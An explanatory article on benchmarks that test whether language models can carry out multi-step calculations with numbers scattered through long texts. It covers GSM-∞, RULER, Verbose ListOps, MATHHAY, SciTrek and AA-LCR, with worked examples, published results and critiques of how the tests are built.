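# Testing whether language models can calculate in several steps with numbers scattered through a long text

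## What the tests ask a model to do

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Everything the model receives at once, including instructions, documents and the question, is its context. Developers give the maximum size of a model's context in tokens. *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) puts *Moby-Dick* at just over 300,000 tokens. Each family of models splits text differently, so token counts from different models are only roughly comparable. On the random character strings used in that paper, a million Gemini 1.5 Flash tokens held about as much text as 700,000 GPT-4o tokens. By 2026, a million-token context was an ordinary product feature (Anthropic, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*).

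A model that accepts a long text may still use it poorly. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, give this as the reason for their public leaderboard at Stanford, which compares models on long inputs. In one family of such tests, which involves calculation, the test-maker scatters a few sentences with numbers through a long text and asks a question whose answer the text doesn't state. The model has to find the numbers, calculate new ones from them and combine the results. A sentence that holds a needed fact is called a needle. Text that only adds length is called filler, and text that resembles a needle but isn't needed for the answer is called a distractor.

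### A small problem

Suppose that a long report contains these four sentences, each many pages away from the next:

- A is 14.
- B is three times A.
- C is B minus 5.
- D is A plus C.

The letters can stand for anything countable, such as the vans at four depots. The model reads the report and then has to answer the question "What is twice D, minus B?" The solution is as follows.

B = 3 × 14 = 42
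C = 42 − 5 = 37
D = 14 + 37 = 51
2 × 51 − 42 = 60

Of the four quantities, only A has its value in the text. The values of B, C and D are intermediate values: the text does not state them, and the model must derive them and then use them again. (The comma in the question matters. Without it a reader could take the question to mean twice the difference between D and B, which is 18.)

To arrive at 60, a model must find all the relevant sentences, since each contains information the others lack. It must also attach each number to the right thing. If the report mentions that A was 12 a year earlier, a model that uses the 12 will answer 50 even if it does everything else correctly. The model must then derive new values correctly. If it reads "three times A" as "three more than A", it gets 17 for B and a final answer of 35. It must also keep track of the values it has derived. B's value of 42 is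 used to calculate C and again in the last line, after two other values have been derived, and a model that uses 37 there instead answers 65. Finally, the model must complete every step, because if it stops at D, it answers 51. A score based only on correct final answers counts all these errors the same way.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, divide the task somewhat differently, into five skills. The first four are finding a fact, telling it apart from similar ones, combining facts from several places, and working out the relations between them. The fifth, "dynamic state tracking", covers deriving values, holding them and computing a result, and they place it at the top of the hierarchy. In their example, a model must assemble figures from the first halves of 2023 and 2024 before it can compute the growth of the drug company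 Sanofi's revenue share.

Their own scores do not follow the order of that hierarchy. Qwen3-30B-A3B-thinking-2507, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 74% on plain finding, 42% on finding among look-alike distractors and 60% on calculation. Its lowest score, 32%, was on questions about which documents contain which items. The tasks differ in more than the skill they target, so the scores cannot be used to rank the skills. They suggest, though, that matching a number to the right item can be harder for a model than the arithmetic.

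### Writing the steps down

A model can keep an intermediate value more easily if it may write before it answers. If it writes "B = 42", that line becomes part of its input, and it can read the number back later. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought, and developers now train thinking models to produce long ones before every answer. A model that must answer at once has to carry the 42, or something equivalent, in its internal state. It is hard to tell from outside whether it does so, and *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (2026) found that what looked like a computed value inside one small model was mostly a digit copied from the problem.

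Writing out its reasoning also helps a model organise the work. *RULERv2*, a set of tests from 2025, compares solving a problem in one step with first retrieving the relevant facts and then solving it. Models did better with the two-step method, and those that wrote out their reasoning tended to use it without being told to.

A model can work out a value correctly and then fail to use it in the next step. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a problem even smaller than the one above: x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, x3 is x2 plus 46, and the question is the value of x3. When the question came directly after the problem, the model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces in between, it repeated the equations correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100. Three lines later, it wrote that it did not have the value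 of x2 and so could not determine x3.

The example is a single response, but a broader experiment in the same work suggests the same for small models. Du and colleagues gave models a list of 50 variables with their values and asked for the sum of three. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 96% right without filler text. When essays were added to lengthen the context to about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points, while its accuracy at reciting the list word for word fell by only 8. In a milder version that used blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors on this task even at 30,000 tokens. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems.

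### From one needle to a chain

Early tests of long contexts only asked a model to retrieve a fact. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces them to trials in which researchers hid a passkey in repetitive text and asked the model for it. Greg Kamradt made the idea famous in 2023 with a test in which the model had to retrieve one unrelated sentence from a context filled with essays by the investor Paul Graham. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, the sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

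Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, describe a test of how well models recall a sentence placed in a long text. GPT-4 was tested at 15 text lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the sentence placed at 15 different depths in each. Its recall began to fail in long contexts when the sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1, tested on a finer grid of up to 200,000 tokens, grew steadily less accurate as the text got longer.

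Newer models soon passed this test almost everywhere on the grid. A blog post, *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, plausibly attributes this to the needle being unrelated to the text around it, so a model only has to find the sentence that doesn't fit and repeat part of it. In the small problem above, the single-needle test is like asking only for the value of A. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) calls the plain version largely saturated, meaning that recent models' scores are too close to perfect to tell the models apart.

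The next step was to hide more needles. Gola (2024) argued for this in *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, noting that many applications have to collect several facts and then reason over them. A month later, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the chipmaker Nvidia, introduced 13 tasks, several of which vary the number and kind of needles. In one variant, the text holds many needles of the same form but the question concerns only one, so the rest act as distractors. In others, the model must return several values, and leaving one out lowers the score. Yi-34B, an open model that the team examined closely, lost about 15 points when the number of questions rose from one to eight. It lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when distractors filled the whole text.

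More needles do not always make a test harder. Roberts and colleagues asked models for up to 25 values at a time and found that, for the stronger models, the length of the text mattered far more than the number of needles. Models still make mistakes on some tests with several needles. In one of these, MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the second. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on a version of this test at a million tokens, and described that as the best result among leading models at that length.

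In all these tests the model can treat each needle separately, but variable tracking, another RULER task, links them. The text contains assignments placed far apart, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must list every variable that holds 12345. In their main experiments Hsieh and colleagues used one chain with four links, so the model had to return five names. They also supplied the opening words of the reply so the model would answer directly instead of explaining itself. Longer chains and additional chains lowered Yi-34B's scores. Some of its wrong answers were empty, and others named variables from a different chain.

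In a variable-tracking problem, the four sentences about A, B, C and D would become "A is 14", "B equals A", "C equals B" and "D equals C", and the question would be which letters stand for 14. A model must still find each sentence and follow the links, but the value stays 14, so there is nothing to calculate. Hsieh and colleagues meant the task as a minimal stand-in for following a person or thing through a text under different names, not as a test of arithmetic.

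Other chained tests also don't require a model to produce new numbers. Li and colleagues scatter invented statements about family relations through a text and ask, for example, for a person's eldest traceable ancestor. Roberts and colleagues use pairs of random strings in which the second string of one pair is the first of the next, for up to 25 steps. A test of calculation must add operations that produce new numbers, and researchers often generate the problems from graphs that link quantities. If a quantity changes repeatedly, the model must also identify its latest value.

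### Perfect retrieval, poor tracking

A model that retrieves perfectly can still fail to follow a chain, even one without arithmetic. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on three kinds of task. The model had to reproduce four needles from fixed positions, identify the most common words in the text, and track variables through six steps, as in RULER. Each cell of the table gives the number of correct trials out of 30.

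| Context in tokens (approximate) | Four-needle retrieval | Most common words | Six-step variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| 28,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 |

At 2,000 tokens the model could evidently carry out all six steps. At 16,000 it still retrieved every needle but completed the chain in only 30% of trials. These rates are imprecise because they come from 30 trials each. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 48%, and 30 successes with a true rate as low as about 89%. The gap between retrieval and tracking is much wider than that uncertainty. The difference between 9 and 10 successes is well within it, so the table gives no evidence that the model recovered at 28,000 tokens.

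Verma suggests that tracking suffers because the result of each step has to stay available for the next, as the value of B does in the small problem. This is an interpretation, since the experiment recorded right and wrong answers and did not look inside the model. The tasks also came from different generators with different scoring rules, so the chain of steps was not the only thing that changed between columns. Verma left out a measurement of tracking at 8,000 tokens because the records disagreed, so the decline is only known to have begun somewhere between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

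In Verma's first version of the retrieval task, the model recalled all the needles in 25% of trials with four needles and in 85% with eight, although eight should be harder. With eight needles, the program had placed more of them near the end of the text, where the model found them more easily. Verma discarded the result and fixed the positions. The perfect retrieval score from the corrected task applies to those positions and to needles that stand out clearly from the surrounding text.

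The collapse in tracking also applies to only one model, Qwen3-8B. Two larger models of the same generation, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, made no errors on six-step tracking at any length up to 28,000 tokens. The newer Qwen3.5-9B, which is only slightly larger than Qwen3-8B, also made none. Testing Qwen3-8B on retrieval alone would not have revealed the difference.

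## Writing the problem as a graph of quantities

Writing one problem like the A-B-C-D example takes a person a few minutes, but a test needs hundreds at each level of difficulty, and existing collections are too small. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, has about 1,300 test problems, most of which take three or four operations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *GSM-∞* that only 26 of them take eight operations. GSM8K problems are also short, averaging about 60 tokens. The team therefore wrote a program that generates school-style problems of any difficulty and length.

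The program works from a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, where each point stands for a quantity. An arrow from foxes to owls means that a solver needs the number of foxes to work out the number of owls. The program generates a random graph and picks one quantity to ask about. It then lists everything a solver needs to work out that quantity, with each item after the ones it depends on. The length of this list measures the problem's difficulty. The size of the graph controls the length only roughly, so the program generates many graphs and keeps those whose lists are the length the test-maker wants. Finally, it turns the arrows into sentences by filling in templates.

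A small graph of this kind could produce three sentences:

- The number of adult foxes in North Park equals 4.
- The number of adult owls in North Park equals 3 times the number of adult foxes in North Park.
- The number of adult foxes in South Park equals the total number of adult animals in North Park minus 5.

The question is how many adult foxes South Park has.

Owls in North Park = 3 × 4 = 12
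Animals in North Park = 4 + 12 = 16
Foxes in South Park = 16 − 5 = 11

The solution takes three arithmetic operations, the fewest that lead from the stated numbers to the answer. This minimum is the problem's operation count. The A-B-C-D problem has an operation count of five. The count assumes that the solver follows the links one at a time. Someone who notices that the foxes plus three times as many owls make four times the number of foxes can skip a step.

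Zhou and colleagues label every problem with a number of operations, but the labels in their printed samples are higher than the number of calculations needed. In one sample labeled 5, a ranch has 3 eagles and twice as many owls, and the task is to find the total. This takes two operations, 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 + 6 = 9. Another sample labeled 5 needs only one addition. The labels seem to include steps that only copy a value from one quantity to another. The operation counts in GSM-∞ results are these labels, so a 30-operation problem may involve noticeably fewer calculations.

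### Stated and implied operations

In the example, "3 times" and "minus 5" are stated operations, because the text has words for them. The addition of foxes and owls is implied, so the solver has to know that a park's total includes every animal in it. In an everyday case from Zhou and colleagues, Mary earns 20 dollars in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the question is how much she earns that day. In the graph, the total is an ordinary quantity with arrows from its parts, but the program leaves those arrows out when it writes the sentences. The prompt includes an instruction to assume that animals the text doesn't mention do not exist. Without it, North Park could also have badgers, and the problem would have no definite answer.

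The operations a problem can imply depend on how many parts its quantities have. "Foxes in North Park" has two parts, an animal and a place. If all quantities have two parts, a solver can only infer sums, such as the total over all animals in one place. Multiplication needs a third part, as in "the average number of newborn children per adult fox in North Park". If North Park has 4 adult foxes with an average of 3 newborns each and 12 adult owls with an average of 2, it has 4 × 3 + 12 × 2 = 36 newborn animals. The solver has to infer the two multiplications and the addition because the text doesn't state them.

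GSM-∞ has three levels of problem: Symbolic, Medium and Hard. Symbolic problems have no story, only lines such as "assign V705804 = V437110 + 1". Medium problems use quantities with up to two parts, and Hard problems use quantities with three. At first the Symbolic problems asked for the value of one variable. Strong models could follow very long chains of assignments, but they wrote so much that they reached the output limit, which was 4,000 tokens on many services, and their accuracy dropped suddenly for that reason rather than because of the calculation. The team changed the question to ask for every variable with a given value, which makes the problems harder without making them longer.

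### Working backwards

A problem that always runs from parts to totals can imply only addition and multiplication. To get subtraction and division, Zhou and colleagues added a reverse mode. The program builds the graph as before, calculates every value, and then hides one of the starting values. The model has to recover the hidden value from later ones.

In the park example, the program could replace the sentence about the 4 foxes in North Park with one about the 11 foxes in South Park, then ask how many foxes North Park has. The solver adds 5 to 11 to get 16 animals in North Park. These are x foxes and three times as many owls, so x + 3x = 16 and x = 4. A simpler text might give 16 animals and 12 owls, so that finding the number of foxes takes one implied subtraction.

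Working backwards can produce problems with more than one answer. Suppose a park has 12 newborn owls, and the average number of newborns per adult owl equals 7 minus the number of adults. The park could have three adults averaging four newborns each, or four adults averaging three. The equation is quadratic because the unknown number of adults also appears in the average that multiplies it. The generator makes such cases rarer by choosing its hidden quantity close to the end of the chain, where fewer other quantities depend on it. If a problem still leads to a quadratic or higher equation, the generator discards it and tries again.

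### Distractors that grow out of the problem

So far the text contains only what the solver needs. To lengthen it, GSM-∞ adds more quantities to the graph and calculates them from the needed ones. Two such additions to the park example would be:

- The number of adult owls in East Park equals the number of adult owls in North Park plus 2.
- The number of adult foxes in East Park equals 2 times the number of adult foxes in South Park.

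These sentences are distractors. They concern the same animals and have the same form as the needed sentences, and a model can calculate both values (14 and 22). But the arrows only lead out of the needed part of the graph, so nothing in East Park can affect the number of foxes in South Park.

The rule also covers arrows that have no sentence of their own. If a distractor put otters in North Park, they would count towards the park's total and change the answer. A test-maker who adds distractors by hand can easily miss this. In reverse problems, an extra fact can also create a shortcut. If the text also gave East Park's owls as 14, a solver could subtract 2 to get North Park's owls and divide by 3 to get its foxes, without using any quantities from South Park. The answer would still be right, but the problem would take fewer steps than its label indicates.

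Zhou and colleagues chose this design to defeat retrieval systems, which pick out passages of a long text and give the model only those. If such a system can discard everything irrelevant, the test no longer measures how the model handles a long text. The team found that links among the distractors did little to mislead a retriever, and that links from needed quantities to distractors worked much better.

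They compared three set-ups, all with Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta. In the first, the model read the whole text. In the second, a retriever ranked passages by how close they were in meaning to the question and gave the model at most 2,048 tokens. In the third, the model could send the retriever new queries as it worked, for up to ten rounds. On RULER's variable-tracking task, in a context of about 8,000 tokens, the model scored 100% with the whole text, 82% with one retrieval and 98% with repeated retrieval. The filler in that task has nothing to do with variables, so a retriever can drop most of it with little loss of accuracy. On GSM-∞ problems of the same length, both retrieval systems did far worse than the model with the whole text.

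The team tested whether the distractors were responsible by varying the added text while keeping the length at 8,000 tokens. Some problems had random filler such as "The sky is blue." Others had a mock-documentary commentary by GPT-4o about the problem, with an occasional nonsensical mention of a variable. The retrieval system beat the model that read everything on both kinds of text, but when the distractors came from the graph, it could not separate the needed sentences from the rest.

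The park example suggests why. The question mentions only foxes in South Park, so it resembles the useless sentence about foxes in East Park more than the needed one about owls in North Park. But the experiment tested only retrievers that rank passages by similarity. Names in GSM-∞ repeat word for word, so a program that searched for "adult foxes in South Park", then for whatever that sentence mentioned, and so on, could trace the calculation back to its start.

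### What GSM-∞ showed in early 2025

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy at increasing operation counts and summarised each curve by the area under it. The score is the sum

accuracy at n operations (in percent) × distance to the next operation count tested

and runs from two operations to the point where accuracy drops below 5%. If the test covers every operation count, a model that solves all problems up to 20 operations and none beyond scores 1,900. So does a model that solves half of the problems all the way up to 39. The score has no maximum, which is useful for comparing very strong models with weak ones, but it hides the shape of the curve. For that reason the team also reported where accuracy on the hard problems first fell below 50% and below 10%. The table gives some of their results for problems without added distractors.

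| Model | Average area score, three levels | Hard problems: operations at which accuracy is first below 50% | First below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,535 | 100 | above 130 |
| o3-mini | 6,932 | 70 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 24 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 2,096 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 618 | 6 | 17 |

DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored about four times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a thinking model. On hard problems with up to 30 operations, R1 averaged 94% correct and GPT-4o 51%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now useful mainly for the pattern they show.

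For most models, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It stayed near 100% on short problems, fell slowly and then steeply as problems grew longer, and levelled off near zero. Zhou and colleagues fitted sigmoids to the results on medium problems for models as different as o1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and the curves accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

If a model had a fixed probability p of getting each step right, its accuracy after n steps would be pⁿ. Accuracy would fall fastest at the start, and it would take about 3.3 times as many operations to reach 10% as to reach 50%. GPT-4o would then have reached 10% at about 60 operations, and o3-mini at about 230. They actually reached it by 30 and 110. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this rule, reaching 10% at 17 operations rather than the expected 20. The stronger models seem to carry out a fairly long run of steps almost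 without error and then break down quickly. Part of this may be due to output limits, which are most likely to cut off the longest solutions, and to the greater length of problems with more operations.

Reverse problems were usually harder than forward ones. On the medium level, 17 of 18 models scored higher on forward problems, and the average gap across all 18 was about 600 points. GPT-4o scored 3,074 forwards and 1,953 in reverse, while DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on both, with 9,765 forwards and 9,751 in reverse. On the hard level, the average gap shrank to about 150 points, and five models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better in reverse. So the team's conclusion that models reason better forwards holds for most of the models they tested but not for the best one, DeepSeek-R1.

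The team also tried giving a model many attempts. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to estimate the chance p that a single answer is right, then calculated the chance that at least one of N answers is right, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each doubling of N added about the same amount to the area score, so steady gains required exponentially more computation. The measure is also generous, because it counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the N answers was correct.

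With distractors, scores fell as the context grew.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Change from 8,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,182 | 896 | 813 | −31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 935 | 477 | 314 | −66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 927 | 682 | 564 | −39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 184 | 150 | 109 | −40% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B scored the same at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 DeepSeek-V3 scored only a little over half as high as Qwen. The longer texts also contain more distractors, so length alone does not explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues left thinking models out of this comparison because those models were too slow or expensive to run. They tested texts of up to 32,000 tokens, although the generator can produce texts of more than 16 million.

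In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran several models on 500 GSM-∞ problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 87% right, DeepSeek-V3.1 47% and Qwen3-32B 12%. These plain percentages depend on the mix of easy and difficult problems, so they cannot be compared with the area scores of 2025, but they show that these models still differed widely on GSM-∞. Qwen3-32B had made no errors in Verma's six-step variable tracking, which tests whether a model can follow a copied value. The two tests differ in many ways besides the arithmetic, but a perfect score on variable tracking is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will do on GSM-∞.

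Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on questions about long tables, some of which required summing or averaging a column. Its GSM-∞ score rose from 12% to 23%, although the training included no GSM-∞-style problems.

### A calculation told as a story

Sentences from GSM-∞ all sound alike, unlike those in real documents. *Context Is Not Comprehension* (Pan and Williams, 2025) presents Verbose ListOps, which turns calculations into fiction. The calculations come from ListOps, an older set of problems with nested operations. In [MAX 3 7 [MIN 1 9 5] 2], for instance, a solver first finds the smallest of 1, 9 and 5, which is 1, and then the largest of 3, 7, 1 and 2, which is 7. This structure is also a graph, but a simpler one than in GSM-∞, because each result is used in only one later operation.

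In the worked example, the calculation is MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4). The story is set in a spaceport, where an engineer records one crate of cryo-cells from a freighter and two more from a courier, and labels the total "Daily Cell Intake". In a later passage, the characters compare the Daily Cell Intake with four and give the larger number its own name. The text never states that the Daily Cell Intake is 3, so to make the comparison a model has to find the earlier passage, work out the sum and connect it with the label.

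The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories one operation at a time. For each passage it received the operation, the new numbers and the names of earlier results, with strict rules on which numbers it could use. Another model call compared the draft with the rules and sent it back for changes if necessary. A script checked that the required numbers appeared in the passage and that the result did not. Between these passages the generator added scenes without numbers, set in the same fictional world. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the finished story step by step, and the program threw out any story that failed.

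The resulting set has 1,000 stories of about 10,000 tokens each. Each story contains up to eight operations with four to eight inputs each, and the starting numbers lie between 1 and 30. Generating the stories cost about $1,500. For every story, Pan and Williams also gave the models the calculation without the story. They did not ask the models to write out their steps, though thinking models still reasoned before answering.

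Accuracy fell sharply from the bare calculation to the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 100% to 55%, o4-mini from 100% to 48% and DeepSeek-R1 from 98% to 41%. DeepSeek-V3 fell the most, from 94% to 25%. GPT-4.1 fell only from 39% to 32%, but it had already failed most of the bare calculations. With 1,000 problems per model, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

Pan and Williams conclude that models struggle to keep a calculation going amid narrative distraction, but the drop in scores could have other causes. Besides adding distracting scenes, the story is longer than the bare version and words every operation differently. A median, for example, is easy to write as a symbol but hard to express through events in a spaceport. The final question is also vague, because it asks for the final value of a "quantifiable measure related to" the story's main object, such as crystals,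 without naming the quantity. A careful reader of the spaceport story might wonder whether that means the number of crates delivered or the larger of two figures. A language model made the last check on the stories' meaning. If some stories are ambiguous or contain a mistake, even a perfect solver would score below 100%. Having people solve a sample of the stories would show how much of the 45% that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong was due to the model rather than the stories.

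The added scenes are also easier to discard than GSM-∞'s distractors. They match the story in style but contain no numbers, so almost any passage with a number in it belongs to the calculation. A GSM-∞ distractor contains a plausible value that the model must leave out of the calculation.

### Checks on a generated problem

A generator can produce thousands of faulty problems, so the checks have to be automatic wherever possible. The most important check is that each problem has exactly one valid answer. The program that built the graph has the intended answer, but it cannot detect whether its sentences allow a second one. A separate program should read the finished sentences back into equations and look for every solution, including solutions that use a distractor. The text also has to make clear what a total includes, and the question has to name the quantity it asks about, which the question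 in Verbose ListOps does not do.

A model may also be able to reach the answer without doing the full calculation. In the spaceport example, the answer is 4, and that number appears in the story. A model that simply picked the largest number would be right, and so would one that got 2 instead of 3 for the Daily Cell Intake. Operations like maximum, minimum and median often hide an earlier mistake in this way, while a wrong value in a sum normally changes the result. A builder can check for this by changing each intermediate value slightly and seeing whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the problem does not test that step.

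Leaked intermediate values are hard to rule out. A script can search for the digits and the number word, as Pan and Williams did, but the value may be in the text for another reason. For example, the maximum of several stated numbers is always one of those numbers, so it can't be banned from the text. The check has to exclude sentences that connect the value with the quantity, such as "the Daily Cell Intake came to three". A distractor can also leak a value, if the text gives both its value and the way to calculate it.

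Units need attention wherever one quantity is set equal to another. Zhou and colleagues let the number of penguins in a zoo depend on the average number of newborn children per penguin, and they worded their templates so that both are numbers of animals. The sentences are consistent but odd. One in their hard sample adds a head count to an average and lists the same average twice, which a model might reasonably treat as an error. Values should also be sensible, so numbers of animals should be whole and positive. GSM-∞ checks that the needed values are positive and have fewer than four digits, but it does not check the distractors, and the team noticed that strange values in them sometimes confused the models. A wrong answer to a problem with odd wording or values may have little to do with multi-step calculation.

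Names in a problem should carry no information from outside the text. If the Bronx Zoo had 4 penguins in a problem, a model might draw on what it knows about the real zoo. Zhou and colleagues avoided real places, people and festivals. They used three settings (zoos, schools and film festivals) to vary the wording, and Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same in all three. They also replaced phrases like "South Zoo's Penguin" with "Penguin in South Zoo" because long chains of possessives misled models.

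Fresh numbers stop a model from benefiting from having seen the published problems, but it can still benefit from having practised on others from the same generator. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes models trained on newly generated GSM-∞ problems and tested on 1,600 others from the same source, with one to eight operations and up to 3,300 tokens. It compares versions of a model that did different amounts of extra processing, and the gap between them was widest on problems with six and eight operations. Having all the versions practise on the same templates helps that comparison. A test-maker comparing models from different companies can't know which ones have practised on the templates, and so needs new sentence patterns as well as new names and numbers.

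## Building the test from real documents

In a GSM-∞ problem, every quantity has one name and one value. Real documents are less consistent. A company's revenue may appear as $1.34 billion in a sentence and as 1,338,724 in a table headed "in thousands". One patient note may have "BP 120/80" and the next "blood pressure of 120 over 80". The phrase "the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024" covers different months for the software company Smartsheet, whose fiscal year ended in January 2024, and its competitor Atlassian, whose fiscal year ended that June. Equinix, which runs data centers, revised its forecast of some of its 2024 spending between press releases, so a text that contains several of those releases gives several values for one quantity.

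Using real documents gives the test-maker less control. When a program generates the text, the answer is known in advance, but with a real document someone has to work it out and may get it wrong. The model may also have memorized the document's figures during training. Articles that support a sensible question with exactly eight operations, for example, are hard to find, so there are often few questions at each level of difficulty. Test-makers have used language models, databases and people to write the questions, and each method leads to different mistakes.

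### Questions written by a language model

Researchers at Salesforce and Singapore Management University automated almost the whole process in *MATHHAY* (2024). A language model proposed topics, such as sports and energy use, and wrote search queries about events from January to August 2024. A search engine found an article for each query, and their software kept the articles with enough different numbers. The model then wrote questions about one or more of the articles, each with a short Python program that calculates the answer. As a check, the model wrote a second program for each question, and the team kept only the questions whose two programs gave the same result. They then placed the relevant articles among unrelated ones to make contexts of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

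One basketball question asks for the difference between the Golden State Warriors' three-point shooting percentage in one game and that of the player Jrue Holiday. One article reports that the Warriors made 26 of 41 attempts, and another gives Holiday's figure as 44 percent.

26 ÷ 41 × 100 = 63.41463
63.41463 − 44 = 19.41463

The answer key gives the answer to five decimal places, although the 44 is rounded and the true difference could be anything from 18.9 to 19.9. A third article in the collection, apparently about the same game, reports that the Warriors made 15 of 22 attempts in the first half, or 68.2%. A model that used this figure would answer 24.2. Real documents often already contain such distractors, whereas GSM-∞ has to generate them.

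The set has 673 questions. The table gives the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the eight models at the longest length.

| Steps | Articles needed | Questions | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 132 | 73% | 71% |
| Several | One | 228 | 53% | 53% |
| One | Several | 101 | 50% | 54% |
| Several | Several | 212 | 37% | 35% |

Gemini scored 51% overall at both text lengths, but its score fell by 13 to 20 points when questions needed more steps. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 31% to 15% as the text grew. All these models date from 2024.

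Some of the questions don't make sense, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. One question asks for the ratio of eBay's revenue in the second quarter of 2024 to "the monthly revenue in March 2024". One article gives eBay's revenue as $2.6 billion. The other is a guide to keeping customers, which explains a formula using an imaginary business that takes in $80,000 a month. The answer key divides $2.6 billion by $80,000 to get 32,500. Comparing two programs could show that the arithmetic was consistent, but it could not expose this mistake, because the model received the same articles and the same list of extracted numbers both times.

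The team checked 126 of the questions by hand and removed faulty ones. The eight models ranked in nearly the same order on the checked and unchecked questions, with a rank correlation of 0.92, which supports using the full set for ranking. The correlation does not measure how many of the other 547 answer keys are wrong, or what score a perfect solver would get. The checked questions are too few to replace the full set, with only 20 to 46 of each type.

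### Questions from a database

*SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from a database, which makes them firmer. The database covers 662 scientific articles in eight subjects. It holds each article's title, authors and number of references, and records which articles cite which. The team wrote templates for queries in SQL, the standard database language, and the result of running each query is the correct answer. A language model turned each query into an English question. To check that the meaning hadn't changed, the model then turned the question back into a query, and the team kept the question only if both queries gave the same result. Models taking the test receive the full articles, in collections of about 64,000 to a million tokens. There are 2,121 test questions.

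One of them asks how many words there are altogether in the titles of the articles that have exactly 60 references. The query is

`SELECT SUM(title_word_count) FROM articles WHERE reference_count = 60`

and the answer is 13. To get there from the articles, a model has to count the entries in every bibliography, pick out the articles with 60, count the words in their titles and add them up. The reference counts are intermediate values. If the model counts 59 entries in a list of 60, it leaves out an article and gets the wrong total, however well it adds. The chain of steps is short, but a longer collection has more articles and therefore more to count.

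Li and colleagues also gave the models the database tables instead of the articles. The tables average only about 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Articles, about 128,000 tokens | Tables for the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 42.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 53.8% |

GPT-4.1 had to answer without written steps, so its scores are not comparable with those of the three thinking models. All four did far better with the tables. The team attributes the gap to how hard it is to find and keep track of information in long, unstructured text. But the tables already give the number of references and the number of words in each title, so models that receive them do not have to count, which may account for much of the gap. When Li and colleagues looked at questions that every model had failed, they found that thinking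 models often had a sensible plan but made up the counts, especially of references. Giving the models only the title pages and bibliographies would show how much of the difficulty comes from the rest of the text.

The answer keys seem mostly sound. Three people answered each of 120 sample questions from the tables, and for 83% of the questions at least two of them gave the same answer as the database. Three of the questions were ambiguous, all in the group about authorship and citation links between articles. On the shortest collections, o4-mini matched the keys 95% of the time when it had the tables, so most of the other disagreements were probably mistakes by the people. This check would miss errors in the source data. Most of the data came from the search service Semantic Scholar, whose count of an article's references can differ from the printed list. When the team found such differences,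 it corrected them by hand.

### Questions written by people

People can write questions that combine documents in ways no template covers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, had its staff and more than a dozen undergraduates write and check 100 questions for AA-LCR, its test of long-context reasoning. The questions draw on 30 document sets that average about 99,000 tokens, and 63 questions concern company documents. The writers could try their drafts on three older models and had instructions to make the questions hard enough for those models to fail. Testers who then answered the questions from the same documents typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, but largely agreed with the answer key once they saw it.

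One question identifies a company and a quarter only by the net income per diluted share, $0.19, and asks for the total operating revenue and its change from the previous quarter. The model has to search the reports of two data center companies, Digital Realty and Equinix, for this figure, which belongs to Digital Realty's first quarter of 2023. It then needs the revenue for that quarter and the one before, in thousands of dollars.

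1,338,724 − 1,233,108 = 105,616
105,616 ÷ 1,233,108 = 8.57%

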